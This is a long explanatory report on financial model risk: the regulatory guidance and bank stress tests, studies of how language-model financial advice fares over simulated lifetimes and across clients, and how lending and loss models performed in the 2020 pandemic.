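On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US banking agencies issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the guidance that banks had followed since 2011. The old guidance called for banks to test models under a variety of market conditions, including some outside the range of ordinary expectations. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it calls for them to match their controls to their size and to the risk of their models.

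The revised US guidance on model risk management is also not binding. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the FDIC as saying that it sets no "enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements" and that ignoring it "will not result in supervisory criticism". According to RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance site, the guidance doesn't cover generative or agentic AI, and banks should expect separate guidance on AI. If so, a US bank that lets a chatbot advise its customers has less official guidance on testing the chatbot than on testing a credit scorecard.

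The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has five principles for model risk. They took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital. Under them, these banks should record what each model can't do, have someone independent validate it, and adjust its output where it is known to perform badly. The authority's rules also require banks to run reverse stress tests on their business.

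The EU has the most specific rules on data. Under its Capital Requirements Regulation, a bank that uses its own credit models for capital must base default probabilities on long-run averages, with at least five years of data. It must also test its capital against severe but plausible recessions. Five years of data may not include any recession, so the European Banking Authority's guidelines call for a representative mix of good and bad years, and for an adjustment if the data don't contain one. The size of the adjustment is a matter of judgement, for the reasons above. The European Central Bank added expectations for machine learning when it revised its guide to internal models in July 2025.

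These rules all apply to banks, and the EU rules cover models used to calculate capital requirements. None of them requires a technology company to check how its chatbot advises someone who has just lost their job.

### Testing for the last crisis

Critics often complain that stress tests prepare banks for the previous crisis, and the Federal Reserve's scenario partly supports that complaint. In the scenario, unemployment peaks at 10%, the same as in October 2009, and share prices fall 58%, barely more than the 56.8% fall of 2007–09.

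The standard reply is that a scenario isn't a forecast. The Federal Reserve says this several times in its document, and it deliberately makes the scenario harsher in good times so that banks build up capital before they need it. The reply is a good one for loan losses. Any deep recession costs people their jobs, whatever started it, so a bank that can absorb the defaults of a second 2008 can probably absorb those of an equally deep recession with a different cause.

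The reply fails where the scenario moves a variable in the harmless direction. Risk-free rates fall in the 2026 scenario. The Levy Economics Institute argues that the test therefore leaves out a recession with stubborn inflation, in which the central bank keeps rates high while unemployment rises. High rates reduce the value of the bonds and fixed-rate loans that banks already own, and the rules don't count all of that loss until a bank sells. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, had such losses. The test does count the extra income that high rates bring in. The institute thinks this is a key reason why the 2026 test projected a fall in capital of only 1.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 points two years earlier.

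The direction of interest rates matters a lot for this household. If it suffers the job loss and the Federal Reserve's 58% fall in share prices, but its mortgage rate drops by three points along with other rates, it has $14,200 left and needs only $900 a month. Its money then lasts 15.8 months, longer than after the job loss alone. An advice model could therefore look safe in the "severely adverse" scenario and still fail this household if rates rose.

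British supervisors do test for recession and higher interest rates together. FF News' *Bank of England launches the 2025 Bank Capital Stress Test* describes a scenario that combines deep recessions with higher global rates. Milliken (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Bank of England published another scenario, for private markets, in which a geopolitical shock cuts the supply of computer hardware, the British economy shrinks by 4% and the central bank raises rates to 7%. Both scenarios are meant to test weak points, not to forecast, but that defence is convincing only if scenarios together cover the weak points, and one a year is too few to do that.

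The latest US reforms do little about this. Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* on 30 September that the Federal Reserve's board had voted 6–1 to take public comments on its scenarios and models every year and to average results over two years. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks a year instead of one, and the worse result will count, according to 鲍's Chinese news report on the vote, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. The dissenter, Michael Barr, said the changes would weaken the tests and therefore the banks. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official, proposes using the test as a flexible tool for finding weaknesses instead of using it to set capital.

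Appel's suggestion fits advice models better than it fits banks. Capital rules have to treat competing banks alike, which is a fair argument for a single scenario published in advance. A developer testing a chatbot has no such constraint and can run thousands of scenarios cheaply. It also has a good reason to keep some of them private, because a published scenario will eventually end up in the training data of the models it is meant to test.

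## Household advice tested on simulated lives

A stress test examines a household's finances at a single moment. But people may follow a chatbot's advice for years, and their savings when a crisis arrives depend on the earlier advice. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) simulates people who follow a language model's advice every year from age 22 until they die. The March and July versions of the paper reach the same main conclusions.

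### One year of a simulated life

The researchers first asked 1,000 US adults to write three messages to an AI tool. One described their finances, one asked how much to spend over the coming year, and one asked how to divide savings between stocks and safer options. The researchers kept 952 sets of messages. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only about a third mentioned a dollar amount. The study's main strength is its use of real people's messages, because people leave out facts that a researcher would include.

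The researchers then simulated 1,000 people who start work with no savings. Their pay, job changes and spells of unemployment follow US survey data, and their investments earn returns modelled on the historical record. Each simulated year has five steps:

1. The simulation records the person's age, job status, income and savings.
2. It picks a random set of messages from a respondent of similar age, income and job status, and replaces the numbers in them with the simulated person's own.
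3. GPT-5.2 answers the messages in 200 words or fewer.
4. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, turns the answer into dollar amounts for spending, cash and bonds, diversified stock funds, individual stocks, and other risky assets such as crypto and gold.
5. The simulation draws the person's job status, pay and investment returns for the next year and updates the savings.

In one example, a 26-year-old who took home $62,223 a year and had $24,380 saved asked how to go out more without sacrificing savings. GPT-5.2 recommended an emergency fund of three to six months' expenses, investing 15–25% of pay, and a separate account for fun. GPT-5 Mini turned this advice into $44,378 of spending and $17,845 of saving, most of it in stock funds. A year later the person had about $43,300.

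The advice varies from one run to the next. When the researchers sent the same messages five times, the median standard deviation was $3,220 a year for recommended spending and 6.5 percentage points for the recommended share of savings in stocks. Translating a single answer five times produced much less variation ($335 and 1.6 points), so most of the variation between runs comes from the advice itself.

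### Good habits in ordinary years

In every age group, more than 20% of respondents had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, but virtually all the simulated people had more than that by the age of 30. With $10,000, an unemployed household like the one in the earlier stress test could cover its $1,400 monthly gap for about seven months. GPT-5.2 mentioned emergency funds or other accessible savings unprompted in about 84% of its answers, while 6% of respondents mentioned them.

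A third of respondents owned no stocks, while nearly all the simulated people owned some, mostly through diversified funds. The simulated people held about 65% of their savings in stocks on average, and the share fell after age 45. Those who owned individual stocks or assets such as crypto had only 2–3% of their savings in each. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar advice.

These results depend on people following the advice perfectly for decades. The researchers also calculated what would happen if respondents followed it once, starting from their actual finances. The average share they held in stocks rose by only about five percentage points, and many still had little saved, because a large buffer takes more than a year to build. Someone who first consults a chatbot after losing a job has likewise had no time to build a buffer by following its advice.

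### Spending after a job loss

Economists expect a household with savings to use them when its income falls, so that its standard of living changes less than its income. This is called consumption smoothing. Suppose a worker receives $24,000 in benefits during a year out of work, then returns to a job that leaves $48,000 to spend. A worker who spends exactly that income each year spends $24,000 in the first year and $48,000 in the second. If the worker instead takes $12,000 from savings in the first year and puts it back in the second, spending is $36,000 in both years. Ignoring interest, savings end at the level where they started in either case.

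The steady path is better because a dollar matters more to someone who is spending less. Life-cycle models, which calculate the best spending and investment choices over a whole life, usually express this with the formula

satisfaction = c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Here c is a year's spending and γ is risk aversion. At γ = 5, the uneven path is as good as steady spending of about $28,100 a year, which is well below $36,000. A worker with larger savings could spread the $24,000 loss over more years, for example by spending $1,200 less a year for 20 years.

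In the simulation, income falls by about half after a job loss, and GPT-5.2's recommended spending falls by about the same percentage. In the life-cycle model, spending barely falls. The next table gives averages for unemployed people by age. The last column shows the spending of unemployed people who follow the life-cycle model, whose savings differ somewhat.

| Age | Income | Savings | Spending on GPT-5.2's advice | Spending in the life-cycle model |
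|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30–39 | $22,017 | $163,963 | $19,294 | $33,185 |
| 40–49 | $22,838 | $487,529 | $21,539 | $48,613 |
| 50–59 | $21,782 | $1,233,073 | $24,952 | $63,660 |

On average, people in their thirties and forties spend less than their benefits, so they save while out of work. Those in their fifties have over $1.2 million and withdraw only about $3,200 of it a year. Some people may have much less than these averages, but the researchers confirm that the simulated people have sizable savings when they lose their jobs.

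The size of the cut is less certain than its direction. In the March version, Choukhmane and colleagues reported that unemployed people in their forties spent $35,498 on average. That is a much smaller cut, although the text described the same fall of about 50%.

The method could also exaggerate the cut. If an answer names no amount for spending or saving, GPT-5 Mini's instructions set spending equal to income, so vague advice after a job loss is recorded as a deep cut. GPT-5.2's prompt may also omit the person's savings, because it includes them only if the original respondent mentioned them. When the researchers tested both explanations together by giving GPT-5.2 all the person's figures and asking for amounts directly, the response to job loss was nearly identical.

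GPT-5.2 could still be responding sensibly to worry expressed in the messages, which that test does not rule out. The simulation matches people to messages by age, income and job status, but not by wealth. A simulated person with $487,529 may send a message written by someone who was struggling to pay the rent, with only the figures for income, savings and similar facts changed. Messages that mentioned financial hardship did lower the recommended saving rate by about ten percentage points.

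A simpler explanation is that the model has learned general advice to save more and applies it too widely. Tim de Silva, one of the researchers, suggested to Stanford's business school that the model is biased toward saving because many texts say that most people save too little. Saving more is good advice for most workers, but it doesn't help someone who has already saved and now needs the money.

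### Portfolios that drift

If stocks fall and an investor does nothing, stocks become a smaller share of the portfolio. The researchers call this passive drift and compare it with the actual change in the share from one year to the next:

actual change = a + b × passive drift

An investor who restores the original share every year has a slope b of about zero, and an investor who never adjusts it has a slope of 1. Choukhmane and colleagues report a slope of 1.01 for people who follow GPT-5.2's advice and 0.98 for those who follow Gemini 3 Flash's. They cite an estimate of 0.5 for real households, which means these households undo about half of the drift.

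Suppose a household has $65,000 in stocks and $35,000 in cash, and stocks fall by 35%. The stocks are now worth $42,250, or 55% of the total. Rebalancing to 65% means buying about $8,000 of stocks. The table shows the household's total wealth after the next move in the market.

| Choice after the fall | Stocks fall another 20% | Stocks regain their old price |
|---|---|---|
| Let the portfolio drift | $68,800 | $100,000 |
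| Rebalance to 65% | $67,200 | $104,300 |

Drifting costs a few thousand dollars if the market recovers and saves a little if it doesn't. That is a much smaller mistake than selling most of the stocks near the bottom, as the trading agents did in their replay of 2020. For a household whose jobs are at risk, keeping the extra $8,000 in cash may be the better choice.

This result also doesn't show that a chatbot would keep a frightened investor calm. The simulation replaces the savings figure in a message but adds no news about the market, and the model has no memory of the previous year. GPT-5.2 was therefore never told that stocks had fallen. The researchers think the portfolios drift because the model usually advises on where to put new savings and says little about moving existing ones.

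### What a better prompt changed

Some of these faults may come from the questions. MIT Sloan, the business school where three of the researchers work, gives the example of a person who asks only where to invest $50 and then $25 a month. The researchers compared such messages with their own "academic" prompt, which lists the person's age, income, job status and balances, states assumptions about returns and taxes, and tells the model to act as a trained adviser in the client's best interest.

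With this prompt, recommended spending fell less after a job loss and recovered sooner. The model also relied less on rules of thumb. In the March version, the share of saving rates that were multiples of 10% fell from 30.7% to 14.6%. The share of retirement withdrawals at or below 4% of savings, a popular rule among financial advisers, fell from 98.1% to 8.8%.

The separate test in which GPT-5.2 was asked directly for amounts helps explain these improvements. It used the respondents' own messages with the missing figures added, and the proportion of round-number saving rates fell from 31.0% to 18.7%. Most of that improvement therefore seems to come from complete information and a request for exact numbers. Withdrawals hardly changed in this test, and 92.4% were still at or below 4%. The academic prompt probably changed withdrawals because it describes a client who does not care about wealth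 after death.

The prompt did nothing for rebalancing. The slope was 1.00, almost exactly what it was with ordinary messages.

The academic prompt is also poorly suited to a recession, because it has the model assume normal employment risk and average historical stock returns. A laid-off worker who copied it in a downturn would be telling the model to ignore the downturn. A better version would include how long people in the same line of work are taking to find jobs, and would let the model consider a further fall in stocks.

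The way users word their messages also affects their long-term wealth. The researchers ran separate simulations with messages from different groups, keeping job losses and market returns the same. Messages from people who had never used AI for financial advice led to 5.7% less wealth at 60, mainly because the model advised them to save less. Messages from people who missed at least one question on a financial literacy test led to 4.1% less, mainly because a smaller share of their money was in stocks. People with less experience of AI advice or less financial knowledge may therefore enter a crisis with less money.

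### A simulation without recessions

The simulated economy has job losses and market falls, but no recessions. Choukhmane and colleagues assume that investment returns are unrelated to pay, and that the chance of losing a job depends only on a person's age and time in the job, so layoffs don't become more common when stocks fall. A bad year for stocks also doesn't make another more likely. The risk-free interest rate is always 2%, and nobody can borrow, so the study can't test advice about a rate shock or a rising mortgage payment.

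Job losses and market falls still coincide by chance. About 9% of simulated people in their thirties and forties are out of work in a given year. With the study's average return and volatility, stocks fall by 20% or more in roughly 7% of years. Both happen to a given person in about 0.6% of years, which comes to around 125 cases among 1,000 people over those two decades. These cases are too rare to affect the averages much, but the researchers could report separately how the people in them fared.

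The lack of recessions also affects the life-cycle model used as the standard for good advice. For employed people in their twenties, the model keeps 86% of savings in stocks, compared with 45% under GPT-5.2's advice. The researchers note that the best share for young people would be lower if pay were linked to stock returns. GPT-5.2's caution might therefore be closer to right in a world with recessions. The same applies to spending after a job loss, because people should spend their savings more slowly if finding work will take longer.

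This defence works for households with modest savings, like the one in the earlier stress test, but not for the unemployed people in their forties, whose savings averaged $487,529. If their benefits continued, they could spend $48,000 a year for about 19 years before running out of money, even if they never worked again and their savings earned nothing.

The simulated unemployment benefits last as long as the person is out of work, instead of the usual six months or so. A real household may therefore need its savings sooner than a simulated one.

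### Advice that follows one answer

Another way to study advice is to vary the facts about a client and see which ones change the recommendation. Ross and Lo (2026) did this in *One Size Fits None* by generating 1,000 artificial clients and asking leading language models how each should invest. Their sampling method spread the profiles evenly over the possible combinations of client characteristics. Under suitability standards, a recommendation should reflect a client's risk tolerance, age, income, investment horizon and need for accessible cash.

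Ross and Lo then fitted a simple, readable model to each language model's answers and measured how much its predictions depended on each fact. The allocations depended mostly on risk tolerance and only marginally on the other facts. They call this heuristic collapse. Each answer can look sensible by itself, so the problem appears only when somebody compares the answers for many clients. Letting the language models search the web reduced the problem, but unevenly.

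This is a serious weakness for advice in a recession, because a layoff changes a client's income and need for cash, which the models mostly neglected. Suppose two clients both call their risk tolerance moderate, but one has a secure job and the other has just been laid off. A model that relies mainly on stated tolerance would give them similar portfolios, although the second client may have to sell stocks within months to pay the rent.

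Choukhmane and colleagues seem to find a much weaker effect, but their estimate is a poor guide to how strongly the model follows requests for more or less risk. In their data, messages that mention risk preferences lower the recommended share in stocks by only 2.1 points. Their keyword list puts "aggressive" and "conservative" in the same category, so the two kinds of request partly cancel out.

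*Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) supports Ross and Lo's account. It describes a study by Rumpf and colleagues in which a language model was about three times as sensitive to stated risk tolerance as human advisers were. It also cites evidence that people's answers to hypothetical questions about gambling with their income vary more because of error than because of true differences in risk tolerance.

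These findings suggest how a chatbot could make a crash worse for its user. Suppose a client feels less tolerant of risk after a steep fall in the market, and a human adviser would respond by cutting the share in stocks by five percentage points. A model three times as sensitive to that change would recommend cutting it by 15, after prices had fallen. If the client's mood then recovered with the market, the model would recommend buying back at higher prices. The studies didn't test this sequence, but researchers could easily do so by asking a model about the same client before and after a crash.

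### The same household in calm and in recession

Paired prompts, like those suggested for stress tests, can isolate the effect of one fact. Choukhmane and colleagues tested gender this way by adding "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to the start of messages that did not reveal the writer's gender. The "I am a woman" label lowered the recommended share in diversified stocks by 0.54 percentage points. The share was a further 0.96 points lower when a woman had written the message, whichever label it carried. Labels for race had no clear effect.

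A test of crisis behaviour could use the same method. The tester would write in half of the messages that the economy is growing and jobs are easy to find, and in the other half that unemployment has doubled and stocks have fallen by a third. As in the stress tests, neither version should name a past crisis. The tester would also vary whether the person has lost a job, to separate the effect of the household's own trouble from the effect of the wider economy.

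The right advice should differ between the versions. Suppose a household has $15,000 in savings and would receive $1,500 a month in benefits if its earner lost their job. If finding work takes up to ten months in normal times, the household can spend $3,000 a month, or $36,000 a year. If it takes up to 15 months in a recession, it can spend $2,500 a month, or $30,000 a year. A sensible set of recommendations for yearly spending might therefore look like this:

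| | Calm economy | Recession |
|---|---|---|
| Still employed | $48,000 | $46,000 |
| Out of work | $36,000 | $30,000 |

Job loss lowers spending by $12,000 in the calm economy and by $16,000 in the recession. The $4,000 difference measures how much the recession changes advice about a job loss. If a model recommended spending $18,000 in both economies, the same as the benefits, its advice would not account for the household's savings. Advice to spend $36,000 in both would overlook the effect of the recession, and the household would run out of money after ten months.

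The test would need many runs because the advice varies so much. The recommended share in stocks has a standard deviation of 6.5 points, so detecting a two-point difference for a single household would take about 85 answers to each version.

The nearest evidence so far is from the same life-cycle study, where messages that mentioned economic conditions led to a recommended saving rate about four percentage points higher and a share in stocks two points lower than other messages for similar people. Those differences make sense for someone who still has a job and fears losing it. But the keywords range from "recession" and "market crash" to "interest rate" and "cost of living", and people who wrote about the economy may have differed in other ways too. The estimate also combines people with and without jobs, so it can't show whether a recession changes the advice to someone who has just lost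 their job.

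## Lending models in the pandemic of 2020

Lenders were already using automated models to decide on millions of loans when US unemployment soared in early 2020, so their records show what happened when these models were used in a crisis. Many online lenders to small businesses stopped lending within days. Software at car lenders kept approving loans that defaulted more often than those approved by people. The models banks used to forecast losses predicted far more defaults than occurred.

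### A lending platform in March 2020

*Why Did Small Business FinTech Lending Dry Up During the COVID-19 Crisis?* (Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz, 2021) studies a platform that passes small businesses' loan applications to dozens of fintech lenders, which lend online and don't take deposits. The platform handled roughly 10% of US fintech lending to small businesses in 2019. It sent each application to an average of 5.5 lenders, which had data such as the owner's credit score and three months of bank statements. The researchers could see applications, offers and completed loans separately, so they could tell whether businesses had stopped asking for money or lenders had stopped offering it.

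Over twice as many businesses applied to the platform in March 2020 as in March 2019, and the applicants looked safer. Their average FICO score was 671, up from 652, and their bank balances were 47% higher. But these figures reflected past conditions, and a restaurant with a healthy balance in February could have had no customers by late March.

Loan offers peaked at just over 500 a day on 15 March and fell below 100 a day by the end of the month. The share of applicants who received at least one offer dropped from 48% to 14%. Lenders' median response time stayed at one day, so they were not overwhelmed by the extra work. The government's emergency loan programme for small businesses doesn't explain the fall either, because it became law only on 27 March and just four lenders on the platform switched to it.

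Lenders withdrew at different times, and a typical lender kept making offers at its February rate until it suddenly stopped. According to the first draft of *Why Did Small Business Fintech Lending Dry Up During March 2020?* (2021), one lender stopped on 17 March, four on 19 March and five more by 25 March.

Lenders with the riskiest customers tended to leave first. The researchers compared each lender's exit date with its borrowers' median credit score in 2019 and found a statistically significant link for exits in March. The link was no longer significant when they included April, because three lenders with low-score customers had stayed. But all three had cut their lending sharply by 25 March, one of them from about 40 loans a day to fewer than five on most days.

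### Lost funding or distrusted models

In drafts from 2021 and 2022, the researchers argued that this collapse happened mainly because lenders had lost their funding. *Models behaving badly* (2025), the version published in the Review of Finance, instead emphasizes models that no longer suited the conditions.

According to the funding explanation, fintech lenders' funding is less reliable in a crisis than banks' funding. Banks can lend out deposits, which usually grow in a crisis. A fintech lender borrows from other institutions or sells bundles of loans to investors, and its contracts may cut off new money if too many existing borrowers fall behind. At OnDeck, a publicly traded lender, the share of loans with missed payments rose from 7.6% at the end of 2019 to 22% at the end of March 2020. If a lender's contract set the limit at 15%, for example, an increase like that would cut off new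 money no matter how good its new applicants were.

Under the model explanation, a lender has the money but no longer trusts its estimates of risk. It follows its model as usual until managers realise that the model was built for a different economy.

Another possible, simpler explanation is that lenders could still judge risk and saw that some borrowers had become riskier. In that case, they should have raised their prices and moved towards safer customers. The table shows what each explanation predicts and what happened.

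| Explanation | Loan prices | Borrowers who get offers | How lenders withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some borrowers became riskier | Rise | Shift towards safer ones | Gradually |
| Lenders lost funding | Little change | Same mix at each lender | Abruptly, riskiest lenders first |
| Lenders stopped trusting their models | Little change until they stop | Same mix at each lender | Abruptly |
| What the data show | Up about 4 points, in the last week only | Little shift, except away from restaurants | Abruptly, riskiest lenders mostly first |

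The price rise was small for loans this expensive. Ben-David and colleagues put it at 4.9% of the average annual rate at the start of March, which implies that the average was above 80%. In their first draft, they found no rise.

They also used lending patterns from January to sort applicants into those likely and unlikely to get an offer. Both groups' chances fell by about the same proportion in March. Restaurants' chances fell by an extra 18 percentage points, and being in a state under lockdown lowered an applicant's chances by about five points. Lenders therefore reacted to some new risks, but these reactions explain only a small part of the collapse.

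The data are therefore fairly strong evidence against the first explanation, but they do not separate the other two. In the 2022 draft, the researchers acknowledged that a lender that suddenly distrusts its model behaves just like one that has run out of money. Their interpretation changed more between versions than these findings did. In the 2021 draft, they had grouped model failure with riskier borrowers as the "uncertainty channel", so they counted stable prices as evidence against both. In the summary of the published article, they instead took unchanged loan terms as evidence that lenders kept following their old models.

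One test in the 2022 draft comes closer to separating lost funding from distrust of models. It compares different lenders' answers to the same application, so the applicant's risk is the same for all of them. In January and February, lenders with riskier customers were more willing to make an offer. After 12 March this difference disappeared. The researchers took this as a sign of lost funding, since distrust of models should have made lenders with safer customers pull back at least as much. But models may have become less reliable for risky borrowers than for safe ones, in which case lenders with riskier customers had more reason to distrust them.

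The comparison with banks is also inconclusive. The published article notes that banks kept lending and often know their customers personally, which helps when models fail. But banks also had deposits to lend from. A survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City found no change in banks' approval rates in early 2020, but data from another lending platform show that large banks approved 15.4% of applicants in March 2020, down from 27.3% a year earlier. The approval rate among the platform's alternative lenders fell from 57.3% to 30.4%, only a slightly larger proportional drop.

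Public statements support both explanations. Kabbage, a large online lender, said it had cut off credit to conserve cash. A bond backed by its loans fell from slightly above 100% of face value at the start of March to about 6% in early April. But the head of the loan marketplace Fundera said there was "no model that can predict today" whether a borrower would repay.

The two causes could also have worked together. Investors who buy a lender's loans depend partly on its model to value them, so they may withdraw their money if they stop trusting the model. Ben-David and colleagues call model failure only the "likely" cause in the published abstract, which seems about right. Records of how much cash each lender had when it stopped lending would be better evidence, but most of these lenders were private companies.

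### Automated and human approval of car loans

The platform study shows when lenders stopped, but not how their models' decisions turned out. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) examined such outcomes for US car loans, using public filings that record whether software or a person approved each loan.

Comparing the two groups directly would be misleading, because lenders' software usually approves the strongest applicants, rejects the weakest and refers the rest to a credit analyst. Khoei therefore looked for credit scores at which the chance of automated approval jumps, and found one at 720 for Nissan's finance company and two, at 660 and 700, for Volkswagen's. People with scores of 719 and 721 are almost equally creditworthy, but at Nissan those with 721 were more likely to get an automated decision.

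The method has four steps:

1. Take the loans with credit scores within 20 points of a cutoff. There were 179,968 of them, made between 2018 and 2022.
2. Compare default rates just above and just below the cutoff, first for loans made before the pandemic and then for later ones.
3. Calculate how much the difference between the two sides changed. Anything that affected both sides equally cancels out.
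4. Divide that change by the difference in the share of automated loans, because only some borrowers above the cutoff got a different kind of decision.

The last step makes the estimate much larger because it divides by a small number. Once the pandemic began, automated approval was about 5.5 percentage points more common just above a cutoff than just below it, after allowing for its gradual rise with credit score. If defaults became 0.8 points more common above the cutoff, the estimated effect of automation would be 0.8 / 0.055, or about 14.5 points.

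Khoei also compared lenders that rely almost entirely on software, such as Capital One and Ford Credit, with lenders that use both software and people, such as Toyota and Ally. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more defaults rose on automated loans than on manual ones, and how much more they rose at fully automated lenders than at mixed ones.

| Months since the loan began | Effect of automation near the cutoffs | Average default rate near the cutoffs | Effect at fully automated lenders | Average default rate, all lenders |
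|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | +3.6 | 0.3% | +1.2 | 1.2% |
| 24 | +9.1 | 1.4% | +1.9 | 2.9% |
| 36 | +14.3 | 2.7% | +2.6 | 4.7% |

Before the pandemic, automated and manual loans near the cutoffs defaulted at about the same rate. Afterwards, the automated loans defaulted at a clearly higher rate in both comparisons.

The size of the effect near the cutoffs is much harder to believe. An increase of 14.3 points is more than five times the average default rate of 2.7%, and it can't apply to automated loans in general. If a quarter of the sample were automated loans made after the pandemic began, a 14.3-point effect on all of them would add 3.6 points to the average, more than the whole 2.7%. Strictly, the estimate covers only the small minority of loans whose kind of approval depended on the cutoff. The division in the last step also magnifies errors about 18 times, so an unrelated 0.2-point difference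 in defaults would add 3.6 points to the result.

The comparison between lenders gives more plausible figures, but the lenders had different kinds of customers. Before the pandemic, customers of fully automated lenders had higher credit scores than those of mixed lenders (757 against 735) but lower incomes. Khoei adjusted for both, but the pandemic may still have affected the two groups differently in ways that the loan files don't show. Defaults increased more among borrowers with below-median credit scores, for whom the 12-month effect was 2.6 points larger than for other borrowers.

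Compared with manual loans, automated loans became longer and larger, both in amount and relative to the value of the car. Khoei suggests that human underwriters tightened their standards while the software's standards stayed the same. Underwriters could discount credit scores that relief payments had temporarily raised, and could avoid applicants in industries with many layoffs. This is plausible, but the filings record only the loan terms, not the underwriters' reasons. Interest rates on automated loans also rose relative to those on manual loans, and the higher payments may have caused some of the defaults.

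The gap narrowed over the three years after the pandemic began, which would be expected if lenders retrained their models on newer data. People don't seem to be better underwriters in general. Khoei cites a randomised experiment that Jansen, Nguyen and Shams ran in calm conditions, where loans approved by an algorithm defaulted less and earned more than those approved by people.

### LendingClub's grades still ranked borrowers

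LendingClub's record is more favourable to models. Jagtiani, Lemieux and Goldstein (2023), in *Did Fintech Loans Default More During the COVID-19 Pandemic?*, followed over a million of its personal loans outstanding between March 2020 and November 2021. LendingClub had graded each loan from A to G before the pandemic, using a model that draws on more than the usual credit data. The grades predicted defaults better than FICO scores did, both before and during the pandemic.

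About 8.5% of 2019 loans to borrowers with the lowest FICO scores defaulted during the pandemic, compared with about 14% of 2018 and 2019 loans with the worst LendingClub grades, E to G. This gap overstates how well the grades identify risky borrowers, because fewer than 1% of the 2019 loans were graded E or worse, while the lowest FICO group was much larger. A small group at the bottom of a ranking will usually have a higher default rate than a broad one. The researchers' conclusion also rests on other statistical tests.

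These results can be consistent with Khoei's. The LendingClub study tests whether a model still ranked borrowers correctly, while Khoei examines whether software approved loans that a person would have refused or made smaller. As in 2007–09, a model can rank borrowers well and still approve too much lending if everyone's risk has risen. All the LendingClub loans also date from before the pandemic, so the model never assessed an applicant whose credit score reflected relief payments.

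### Defaults that never came

Banks' loss models were wrong in the opposite direction. These models forecast how many existing loans will default so that the bank can set money aside for the losses. Unemployment is often one of their main inputs. The hypothetical lender in the earlier stress test had an equation from 2007–09 that added 0.8 percentage points to the default rate for each percentage-point rise in unemployment. In 2020, that equation would have raised its predicted default rate from 2% to about 11%.

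Cherry, Jiang and colleagues (2021) made a similar calculation for actual US mortgages, estimating how many borrowers would default given their credit records and local economic conditions. The predicted default rate peaked at 6.8%, while the actual rate averaged less than 2%. Comparing a peak with an average somewhat exaggerates the error, but the prediction was clearly too high. Mortgage delinquency fell from 3% to 1.8% during the worst unemployment since the Depression.

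The prediction also depends on how researchers make it. In an earlier conference draft, *Government and Private Household Debt Relief* (2021), the predicted rate was 4.2% and the actual average was 1.7%. Researchers can't observe what borrowers would have done without help, so they can't check which prediction was closer.

The household from the stress test shows why unemployment stopped predicting default. After a job loss, it runs $1,400 short each month. From late March to the end of July 2020, the US government added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, or about $2,600 a month, which would have turned that shortfall into a $1,200 surplus. The household could probably have paused its mortgage payments as well. A model that uses the unemployment rate would count it as a likely default with or without this aid.

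Forbearance is an agreement with the lender to pause or reduce payments, and a borrower in forbearance usually doesn't count as delinquent. The Federal Reserve (2021) therefore counted borrowers who were behind on a mortgage or car loan together with those in forbearance. Their combined share followed the economic cycle closely, although delinquency alone did not. So the models were partly right about who would struggle to pay, but wrong about how many of them would become delinquent.

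CU Times (2021), a trade publication for US credit unions, reported in June 2021 that widespread fears of defaults once relief ended looked overblown.

Forecasters who accounted for government relief made more accurate predictions. In April 2020, Gordon and Jones (2020) predicted in *Loan Delinquency Projections for COVID-19* that delinquency across all loans would rise from 2.3% in 2019 to 3.1% in 2021 without government help, but would not rise in 2021 with forbearance and payments to households. Delinquency on consumer loans at US banks fell from 2.46% in early 2020 to 1.69% a year later. Their forecast with relief was still much closer than one based on unemployment alone. Unlike a bank's automated model, they could read the relief law and build it into their assumptions.

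The same relief helps explain why approval models and loss models erred in opposite directions. Approval models rely mainly on an applicant's credit file, which relief had made look healthier, so they could miss the risk of a layoff. Loss models included unemployment but left out the money that replaced people's wages.

### Pauses, tighter cutoffs and manual overrides

Until enough new defaults had come in to retrain their models, lenders had three main options.

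The simplest response was to stop lending. Kabbage paused its ordinary lending on 29 March. By 8 May it had processed $3.5 billion of loans under the government's emergency programme, more than the $2.8 billion it lent in 2019. In one industry report, only six of 16 fintech small-business lenders were still making loans in the third quarter of 2020. Pausing protects a lender from a bad model, but it also denies credit to good borrowers when many of them need it most.

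Other lenders tightened their rules. OnDeck stopped lending to certain industries and limited withdrawals from some customers' credit lines. LendingClub raised interest rates, approved fewer risky applicants, and made no loans graded below D in 2020. By the end of the year, its delinquency rate was below its historical average. This is weak evidence that tighter rules worked, because delinquency also fell at banks, and LendingClub let struggling borrowers delay their payments.

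The third option was to let people overrule the models. Khoei found that lenders with both software and analysts shifted only about 2.6% of their loans from automated to manual approval. The results above suggest that a larger shift would have prevented some defaults. But experienced underwriters were already busy, and new ones take a long time to train. Lenders that relied entirely on software had no analysts to turn to. Keeping some manual underwriting in calm years would avoid this, but it costs money every year and may pay off only in a crisis.

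Banks also overruled their loss models. *Adjusting loss forecasts for the impacts of government assistance and loan forbearance* treats a model's forecast as an upper limit, the losses that would have occurred without relief, and subtracts an estimate of what relief prevented. The industry calls this adjustment an overlay. If a model predicts a default rate of 6% and managers think relief will prevent 70% of those defaults, the adjusted forecast is 1.8%. If they think it will prevent only 40%, the forecast is 3.6%. The result depends mostly on the managers' judgement, and they had no earlier case to guide them.

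Banks later had to override their models upward instead of downward. According to *From one extreme to another*, an article on Risk.net, models first led banks to set aside too much money, then gave loss figures that lenders considered too low as economies recovered. An equation tied to unemployment can easily produce this swing. With a slope of 0.8, an eight-point fall in unemployment lowers the predicted default rate by 6.4 points, even if relief is about to end and defaults are more likely to rise.

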